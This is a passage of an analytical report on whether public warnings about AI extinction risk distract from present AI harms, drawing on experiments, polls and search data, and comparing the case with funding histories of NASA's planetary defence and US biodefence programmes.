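| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

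Six of the seven changes are positive, whereas most should be negative if reading about extinction made people care less about bias and misinformation. Only the February result, however, is clearly more than chance. The one negative change is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, which is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

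The June experiment did not reproduce that fall. It had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one from each category. Its p-value before adjustment, 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion therefore looks sound for this kind of test, though the May result remains hard to explain. Half of the May participants were British, which may partly explain it.

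The experiments leave much of the distraction argument untested. In the ratings above, participants judged each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious without choosing between them. The first two experiments also had people rank outcomes against one another, but Hoes and Gilardi's main test of the argument focuses on the separate ratings. Participants also answered after a single sitting, not after months of news. More importantly, the argument is mostly about competition for space, such as when a newspaper story about extinction may take the place of one about bias. The experiments didn't test this competition because the researchers decided what everyone read, and nobody in the extinction group lost a story about bias that the control group got to read.

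Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

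Longer texts can have larger effects on some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk and other severe harms. Afterwards, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Their expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed. Surprisingly, given the subject of the articles, the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The loss of confidence in testing could be awkward for safety researchers, since testing is one of the main remedies they propose.

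A live event changed people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the general public, so the results are weak evidence of how a random group would react. The survey covered only existential risk, so it can't show whether concern about present harms changed.

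### What people searched for

Search records measure attention more directly than survey ratings do. Interest in present harms did not collapse when the risk of extinction from AI became news in the spring of 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards than between the launch of ChatGPT and that spring.

In a regression on searches from January 2022 onwards that controls for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk is associated with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright. It is also associated with rises of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and about 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of extinction talk. For most other topics, people and organisations in the analysis, the association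 is too weak to distinguish from zero. One possible reason for the increases is that reporters who covered the warnings also asked the critics for a response.

This is weak evidence. The regression isolates the effect of extinction talk only if no outside event influenced both kinds of search, and several events could have. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about a week before the open letter that called for a pause. Searches are also a poor guide to what legislators work on. They do count against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which the public stops looking at present harms once it hears about extinction. Testing whether catastrophe work takes money from work on present harms would require grant records.

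### Which messages move people to act

Even if extinction talk doesn't distract anyone, it may be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it is. They note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

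An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling. A message picked as most compelling and least compelling equally often scored zero.

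Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second, with children scoring most consistently across messages. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its average. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and without that line its average was zero.

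This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well but can't show how strong any of them is. Someone who would march over all 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would do nothing about any of them. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone later signed or wrote anything. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

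A survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) shows why concern is a poor measure of willingness to act. In June 2025, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% are concerned about loss of control. Concern was about equally common for all these dangers, but the message test found large differences in what people thought would motivate them. As a problem in its own right, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

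The four researchers have a professional interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI policy, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as people moved to act by the argument about extinction, and they recommend widening the public message to include jobs and children, as a way to win laws that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

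They attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's tendencies to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with information that relates to their own lives. The message test measured none of these tendencies. At Harvard, newcomers who heard a very blunt version of the extinction argument came to agree with it more, although they had already been curious enough to attend.

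A much larger experiment on climate change measured effort as well as opinion. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to one of 11 messages and exercises or to a passage from a literary text. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, they offered participants the tedious task of checking pages of numbers, and paid for a real tree for each page checked, up to eight pages.

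A gloomy message, designed to arouse negative emotions, increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain of the 11 interventions. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned, and it reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. A frightening message may therefore spread widely but reduce support among some of the people it reaches.

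The exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief more than any other, by 2.3 points out of 100, but it also appeared to reduce tree planting. Part of the reason may be time, because the exercises that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, and participants may have grown tired and stopped. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five other exercises increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. These results are a reason to be cautious about ranking messages by people's own predictions of what would make them act.

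### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Ten months later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew enormous attention with a resignation post saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios covered an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the risk of extinction was above 10%, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), in *Time*, described growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action.

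The attention Coxon's warning received doesn't refute the message test, which used short, unsigned statements. The warning came from a named person and was tied to a resignation. These details may make extinction feel less abstract, but nobody has tested whether that explains the attention.

Polls in the following weeks found widespread concern. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll which also found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

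These figures do not show that the resignation caused a jump. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% already thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Yet *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which only 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. Much of the spread probably comes from the wording, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat without thinking extinction is likely. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted that questions about concern are also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether people should allow for how improbable they think the event is.

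Quinnipiac asked one question in the same form before and after the resignation. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Three weeks of news about extinction apparently left people about as worried about AI in their own lives as before, whereas the distraction argument predicts that they would become less worried. The question is too broad to rule out changes in concern about particular harms, but the result fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

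Concern that AI will end humanity has grown since 2023, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Campaigns that rely on the extinction frame may now find it harder to build support in both parties than they would have in 2023.

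Before September, this concern had very little effect on which issues voters ranked highest. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain suggested that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives.

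Support for regulation was much broader after the resignation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In early October, 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, so repeating Jain's question about top issues would provide better evidence of whether the warnings changed anyone's priorities.

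Trust in the companies that issue many of these warnings is low. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Some of those leaders had signed the extinction statement, so people can evidently take a danger seriously without trusting some of the best-known people who warn of it. Trust was already low before Coxon's warning, when Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Coxon also accused two AI companies, which may have made the warning more believable to people who already distrusted them. Pollsters would need to ask separately about trust in safety researchers who work outside the companies or leave them in protest.

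## Money from added benefits: the search for hazardous asteroids

Framing a risk as a catastrophe can worry people without bringing in money. The search for hazardous asteroids is a good example, because hardly anyone disputes that a large impact would be terrible. Planetary defence, which means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and learning to deflect them, grew out of a mass-extinction scenario. NASA, the US space agency, spent only a few million dollars a year on it until 2010, but almost $300 million in 2024. In between, the field widened its mandate to include smaller impacts, and then found ways to be useful to more powerful programmes.

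### From extinction to regional damage

Interest in the danger dates largely from 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues linked the extinction of the dinosaurs to the impact of an object 10 to 15 km across. Impacts on that scale are tens or hundreds of millions of years apart. Astronomers who wanted a search therefore tried to identify the smallest impact that could harm the whole world. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) explains that they settled on asteroids more than 1 to 2 km across, which could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests everywhere. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years, at a cost of about $3 million a year.

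This cheap search soon relieved most of the original fear. By about 2004 astronomers had found all the near-Earth asteroids larger than 5 km, roughly the size that could cause an extinction, and none was due to hit Earth in the following century. Large comets remained a small risk. Astronomers had also found about 60% of the asteroids larger than 1 km, and they began to consider whether to search for smaller ones.

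Morrison, who had chaired NASA's first major study of the hazard, showed why this was a hard choice. The hazard from impacts of a given size is the number of people each would kill multiplied by how often they happen. A global disaster happens once or twice in a million years and could kill a large part of humanity, so each person's yearly chance of dying in one is roughly one in a million. Smaller impacts are much more frequent, but most hit the sea or thinly populated land, and the yearly risk from all of them together is about one in 100 million. In a world of 6.5 billion people, that averages thousands of deaths a year from global disasters and a few dozen from smaller impacts, although in almost every year nobody dies.

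Smaller asteroids also take bigger telescopes to find, because one 140 m across reflects about a fiftieth as much light as a similar one 1 km across. Morrison estimated that a search for smaller asteroids would cost at least ten times as much as the existing one and address a risk at least ten times smaller. Each dollar would buy at most a hundredth as much safety. The main argument for going ahead anyway was that governments should protect people from preventable disasters.

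Congress chose the wider goal in 2005, when it passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act. The law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m across by 2020, and made warning of impacts one of the agency's official purposes. An object 140 m across could devastate a region but would not threaten civilisation.

Lowering the severity threshold widened the search without replacing its original aim. A telescope that can pick out a 140 m asteroid can also find the large ones that earlier searches missed, which Morrison expected to remain the deadliest part of the hazard. The lower threshold also kept the field from running out of work. NASA reached the 1 km goal in about 2010, but by September 2014 it had found only 24% of the objects covered by the new goal, according to *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit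 by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

### Where the money came from

The 2005 law came with no budget. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) tracks the spending year by year. Dreier heads space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for planetary defence. The table gives Dreier's figures in millions of dollars. A US fiscal year begins in the previous October. DART is a spacecraft NASA built to test whether it could deflect an asteroid.

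| Fiscal year | White House request | Final budget | Of which DART | Of which searches and related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – | 40 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
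| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 | 59 |

For about five years after the law, the search cost less than the travel budget for staff at NASA headquarters. In early 2010, the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and began to consider sending them to an asteroid instead. In the same budget request, it asked for five times as much money to look for asteroids, "which may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Congress provided only $7.8 million that year but provided the full amount requested the year after.

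The request doubled for 2014, when NASA proposed to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it told Congress that the results of a larger search "will support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid".

The third increase paid for DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test. This time Congress acted first, giving planetary defence more than the White House had requested in 2017 and 2018 and funding DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier suspects the reason was local, since the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing work on a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to follow it.

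In each case planetary defence gained funding by also meeting another group's need, much as a laboratory network built for biological attacks can win support by also handling ordinary outbreaks. But the added benefit was a destination for astronauts or work for engineers, which had little to do with near-term harm. After 2005 the field could already point to a smaller, more frequent harm, yet its budget barely changed for five years.

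### How well the explanation holds up

Dreier reasons that the case for a search was as strong in 2005 as in 2010, so a change in politics must explain the money. But early in 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also published a report with examples of what larger budgets could achieve. NASA cited both that report and the plans for astronauts in its 2011 request, and Dreier accepts that the report helped lay the foundations for the increase. There is no good way to separate the two influences on that request. The report is a less likely explanation for the doubling in 2014, because by then it was several years old and the retrieval mission was new.

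The quotations from the budget requests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because officials who had already decided to spend more on asteroids would still have had good reason to mention the president's new plans for astronauts.

Another possible cause is the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. It was only 18 m across, but it injured more than 1,000 people. Dreier points out that the White House had settled its request for 2014 by then. But Congress decided on that request after the explosion, which may have made it more willing to provide the money. Congress had also funded the requests in full in 2012 and 2013, so it was willing to pay even without the meteor.

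Three budget increases are little evidence for a theory, and two of them came from the same administration. One check is what happened after NASA abandoned the retrieval mission in 2017 and its astronaut programme lost interest in the search. Funding for searches and related work fell to $35 million in 2018, but rose to $59 million in 2019 and never returned to anything like $4 million. Either the astronaut plans only partly explain the earlier increases, or the search had gained enough supporters of its own to keep its funding without those plans.

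Dreier's low opinion of the law fits its first five years better than its first twenty. NASA's auditors used the law's target to press the agency for action. After they criticised the search programme in 2014 for lacking structure, NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 2020 they recommended that NASA ask for enough money to meet the target, and the agency later committed to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find hazardous asteroids. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, lists the 2005 law as the source of the telescope's requirements.

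Congress also pushed for this telescope when NASA hesitated. NEO Surveyor needed about $170 million for 2023, but NASA's leaders, whose other planetary missions were over budget, asked for $40 million. Congress gave it $90 million, as Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* recounts. Republicans on the House science committee complained that NASA had failed to carry out the 2005 law. The law therefore helped bring in money, though more than fifteen years after it passed and partly against NASA's wishes.

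A scare in early 2025 was a more recent test of whether close calls bring money. Astronomers calculated that 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 m across, might hit Earth in December 2032. The estimated chance reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to almost nothing after further observations (The Space Review, *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense*, 2025). Near the peak of public interest, Jared Isaacman, then the nominee to lead NASA, wrote that planetary defence "seems disproportionately underfunded".

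The White House's next detailed budget request, published that May, proposed to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half but to give planetary defence $304.2 million, slightly more than the $296.7 million of 2024, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The scare may have helped to protect the programme, but it does not appear to have brought money for new work. The whole increase was for NEO Surveyor, which was already under construction, and the request cut the rest of planetary defence from $41 million to $38 million.

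### Popular with the public, less so with scientists

Morrison recalled that the search for large asteroids had not seemed an obviously good idea when astronomers first proposed it, though by 2005 most people who knew the subject considered it a "no brainer". He still worried about its reputation, because newspapers had run several stories about possible impacts that astronomers ruled out within a day or two, and the public might conclude that astronomers were "crying wolf".

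The public does not seem to have reached that conclusion. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list. Support was similar among Democrats (64%) and Republicans (57%), and a 2018 survey had found much the same. Only 12% said sending astronauts to the Moon should be a top priority, and 11% said so of sending them to Mars. Asteroid searchers had thus gained money by tying their work to astronaut missions, which the public considered much less important than monitoring asteroids.

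These surveys can't show that popularity caused the early growth in funding, since even the first came eight years after the White House requested the first big increase. Respondents also rated NASA's tasks without weighing the asteroid search against hospitals or tax cuts, so the surveys, like the polls on AI regulation, are weak evidence of what people would give up.

Planetary defence had less prestige among the scientists it competed with for money. NASA's science programme mostly funds exploration, while planetary defence is an applied science meant to protect people. NASA OIG found that this difference had put planetary defence at a disadvantage in mission selection, funding and research. The disadvantage directly affected NEO Surveyor, which repeatedly entered NASA's Discovery competition for planetary missions under its earlier name, NEOCam. It reached the final stage but never won.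 Its main purpose was to find dangerous objects, and it competed against missions designed to answer scientific questions.

NASA solved this problem in 2018 by giving planetary defence its own budget line, separate from the research account that had paid for asteroid searches. DART became the first mission on that line, and NEO Surveyor the second. Planetary scientists have since become more welcoming of planetary defence, and they included it for the first time in their priorities for 2023 to 2032.

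Planetary defence has even begun to help other projects keep their funding. The 2026 budget request would have ended funding for OSIRIS-APEX, a science mission on its way to the asteroid Apophis. Congress restored part of the money, and the mission's lead scientist, Dani Mendoza DellaGiustina, partly credits the mission's value for planetary defence.

### What the money bought

NASA's programme of ground-based searches and related research had a budget of about $41 million in 2025, almost the same as in 2014 and worth less after inflation. Nearly all the growth in planetary defence spending over that period went to spacecraft. In September 2022 one of these, DART, hit the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit around a larger companion. This was the first demonstration that deflection could work, but the mission found no new asteroids.

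The needs of planetary defence's allies therefore affected what it worked on as well as how much money it received. The astronaut programme needed more asteroids to choose from, which was what the searchers wanted anyway. The Maryland laboratory needed a spacecraft to build, so the money went to deflection. In 2005 Morrison had found that experts disagreed about whether to work on deflection before anyone had identified a threat. The search eventually benefited too, because DART established the line of missions that now funds NEO Surveyor.

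That telescope will detect the heat of asteroids that are too dark to see easily in visible light, and will look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. Years of tight budgets raised its expected cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028. In July 2026 GAO reported that the project was still within those limits, but its reserves were low, NASA had needed to replace faulty detectors, and there were delays at a test facility. In October NASA was still building the spacecraft, and the sunshade was nearly ready (NASA, 2026).

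Congress has continued to protect NEO Surveyor. *Deja vu*, a Space.com article, reports that lawmakers rejected the deep cuts proposed for 2026 and kept NASA's science budget at roughly $7.25 billion, but that the White House proposed many of the same cuts again for 2027. In May 2026, House appropriators responded with a bill that included $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. In November, Senate appropriators recommended $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, about $6 billion more than the White House wanted (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

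The search has progressed more slowly than its budget has grown. The share of 140 m objects astronomers had found rose from 24% in September 2014 to about 40% in January 2019, but only to about 45% by April 2025. Part of the slowdown may come from revised estimates of how many such objects exist. More than half of the objects were still undiscovered five years after the legal deadline. NASA expects to need 10 to 12 years of observations with NEO Surveyor to reach 90%. If the telescope launches in 2028, the search would reach that target in about 2040, twenty years after the deadline.

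The larger budget may not last that long. In its 2026 request, NASA projected that planetary defence funding would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, once the agency had finished building NEO Surveyor. It had no further planetary defence mission planned. The office in charge had one full-time civil servant in May 2025, the same number as in 2014, when the programme was smaller. Two internal reviews pointed out the staffing problem in 2023, but officials told the auditors that neither had led to any change.

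## Programmes that serve two purposes: biodefence and public health

Biodefence, the protection of people against attacks with germs or toxins, has more direct everyday benefits than the asteroid search, because a laboratory or vaccine factory that a government builds for an attack can also help in an ordinary outbreak. A dual-purpose programme is one that is funded to address one concern but also serves another. The United States has run such programmes on a large scale since 2001, and scientists have disagreed about whether they helped or harmed research on everyday diseases.

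### From the anthrax letters to "all hazards"

In autumn 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a 2005 review of the work of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research in the United States. NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.66 billion in 2005, and it began funding regional research centres and high-security laboratories around the country.

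Local public health also benefited at first. In January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, with $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, many of the country's roughly 2,000 laboratories used money from this period to buy equipment, hire staff and begin identifying germs by their genes. These improvements help with food poisoning as much as with anthrax, but the surge in spending was brief.

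The biodefence mandate was at first slow to expand to natural disease. The SARS outbreak of 2003 showed that a natural disease could be as dangerous as an attack. Yet when Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in 2004 to buy drugs and vaccines, it limited the money to terrorist threats such as smallpox, anthrax and nuclear radiation. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* dates the expansion to 2005, when avian flu made headlines and the government budgeted hundreds of millions of dollars for flu vaccines.

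In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which covers emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural". All-hazards preparedness means using the same staff, laboratories and stockpiles whatever the cause of the emergency. The law also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to finish developing drugs, vaccines and tests. Between 2010 and 2019 BARDA spent $959 million on new antibiotics, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. A law that grew out of concern about bioterrorism thus led to funding for work on an everyday hospital problem.

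This added to the original mandate rather than replacing it, because the government went on buying anthrax and smallpox vaccines. But the wider mandate came without stable money for routine public health. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports gains after 2001, such as nearly all health departments becoming able to mobilise staff and hand out medicines in an emergency. It also reports that the main federal grants for this work later fell 40% below their 2006 peak. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* that the federal programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies shrank from 2003 to 2018.

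### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005 *Science* published *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* by Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005), addressed to the director of NIH. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, its 758 signatories had all received NIH grants or helped to choose who got them. They complained that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and scientists away from other research on microbes, citing counts of NIAID grants as evidence. The last column of the table adjusts their figures for the different lengths of the two periods.

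| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change in grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority weapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Biologists study model microbes to learn how microbes in general work, often choosing them because they are safe and easy to grow. The signatories said that grants for research on weapon agents grew by 1,500%, though a rise from 33 to 497 is closer to 1,400%.

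One signatory, Carol Gross of the University of California, San Francisco, still had grants but called the effect on the field "pretty devastating", especially for young scientists, in an article from UCSF. Another accepted the need for bioterrorism research but thought that politics was driving the shift. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists soon joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. Congress found biodefence credible enough to give it more than a billion dollars a year, but hundreds of the scientists best placed to judge the research thought the government had its priorities wrong.

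NIAID replied within two weeks, in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It argued mainly that biodefence had taken no money from other research. NIAID said the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefence and was choosing whether to give it to NIH, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. Without biodefence, it said, NIH would have received about $1.5 billion less in 2003, with similar reductions in later years.

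NIAID also found three faults in the letter's counts:

- The second period was eight months shorter than the first.
- The signatories had looked at grants from only four review panels, when between 21 and 30 panels were judging applications on how bacteria work.
- They had searched a database of grant summaries, in which a word such as "plague" turns up in many projects that don't study the plague bacterium.

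The falls are still sizeable after allowing for the first fault, as the table shows. The second fault is more serious, because research that seemed to vanish may have gone to other panels. NIAID said the total number of grants on how bacteria work rose sharply once the biodefence money arrived. But it gave no count of grants on model microbes, so it never directly addressed the letter's best-known figure.

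The two sides were also counting different things. NIAID's budget for everything outside biodefence, which includes HIV, malaria and immunology, rose by 52% between 2000 and 2005. A total that large can grow while a small speciality within it shrinks. Even the total number of non-biodefence research grants fell by about 6% between 2003 and 2005, although the money in those grants rose. The average grant therefore cost more, which NIAID attributed to inflation and a flattening budget.

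NIAID had a stronger argument about diseases that already make people ill. Its biodefence money also paid for research on drug-resistant tuberculosis, influenza and common causes of food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding for outside research rose by 270% for salmonella and by 560% for shigella, which causes dysentery. The letter itself had listed tuberculosis, salmonella and shigella as important to public health.

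### What the other work would have received

The argument about the $1.5 billion suggests a general test of displacement, which is to subtract the funding other work received from the funding it would have received without the new programme.

Suppose an institute spends $100 million a year on ordinary infections. The government then adds a $60 million programme on weapon agents, and the next year the institute spends $104 million on ordinary infections. The share of the budget spent on ordinary infections has fallen from 100% to 63%, but whether the programme reduced that spending depends on how much the institute would have spent on them without it.

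| If there had been no new programme at the institute | Ordinary infections would have received | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| The government gives the $60 million to the army | $104 million | none |
| The government gives $10 million of it to the institute's existing work | $114 million | $10 million |
| The institute loses political support and its budget hardly grows | $101 million | −$3 million, a gain |

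Biodefence funding can make up for a cut to research on ordinary infections if enough of the work it pays for serves both purposes. If research on ordinary infections loses $10 million, but $15 million of the biodefence programme pays for work that also helps with those infections, the net gain is $5 million. If the overlap is only $3 million, the net loss is $7 million. People therefore need to know how large the overlap is to judge whether a dual-purpose programme helps.

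Growth in NIH's budget outside biodefence gives a rough guide to how much funding NIAID's other research would have received without the biodefence programme. That budget grew by 30.6% between 2001 and 2005. At the same rate, NIAID's budget for other research would have risen from $1,999 million to about $2,611 million. It actually reached $2,646 million, so by this measure biodefence did not reduce NIAID's total funding for other research.

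The comparison would miss any effect that biodefence had on all of NIH at once. Growth in NIH's other research slowed from 15.1% in 2001 to 1.8% in 2005. The end of a long-planned doubling of the NIH budget probably explains much of the slowdown, but competition from biodefence may have contributed.

NIAID's argument is also more convincing for 2003 than for later years. In 2003 the money was new and might well have gone to another department. By 2005 it was an established part of a budget that had almost stopped growing, so Congress could have moved some of it to other research at NIH. The test can therefore give different results for the same programme in different years.

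A new programme can draw researchers as well as money away from other fields. When asked whether this was happening with biodefence, NIAID did not deny it, but replied that the researchers were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease and that scientists always move into new fields. Experienced scientists take years to train, so a field can lose people to a well-funded one even if its own budget isn't cut. The distinction between losing money and losing people also matters for AI philanthropy.

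### How much of the money really serves both purposes

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, assigned 88% of the president's fiscal 2014 request for civilian biodefence ($5.86 billion of $6.69 billion) to programmes with both biodefence and other goals. The other $835 million was for programmes that dealt only with deliberate attacks, such as BioWatch, a system for detecting germs released in an attack. For the whole period from 2001, they put the totals at $64.9 billion for programmes with multiple goals and $13.9 billion for those that dealt only with attacks.

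These figures may overstate how common double use is. Sell and Watson classed a programme as multi-purpose if at least one major part of it was for biodefence and it also had some other objective, and they counted its whole budget. A $100 million programme that spent $95 million on anthrax and $5 million on general immunology would count in full, as would one that divided its money equally. They also classified programmes by purpose, not by results. A hospital may write an emergency plan for both attacks and epidemics but never use it.

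The label can be wrong in the other direction too. Sell and Watson classed the main BioShield fund, worth about $5.6 billion, as purely for biodefence. But they show that the government later moved $137 million of it to pandemic flu, $304 million to NIAID and about $1.6 billion to BARDA. NIAID and BARDA both do work with wider uses.

Sell and Watson's 88% describes programmes already connected with biodefence, not all spending on health emergencies, because they left out programmes solely for pandemic flu and general disaster programmes that didn't mention biodefence. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated funding for the wider group at $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017. More than half was for broad preparedness and about 13% was specifically for bioterrorism. They made their own estimate because neither Congress nor the White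 House budget office officially tracks these programmes as a group.

Serving two purposes didn't always protect a programme from proposed cuts. The 2014 request would have reduced the hospital preparedness programme by about a third, to $254.5 million, while adding $250 million for BioShield, which was aimed at attacks and had fewer everyday uses. One year's request is little evidence of a general pattern.

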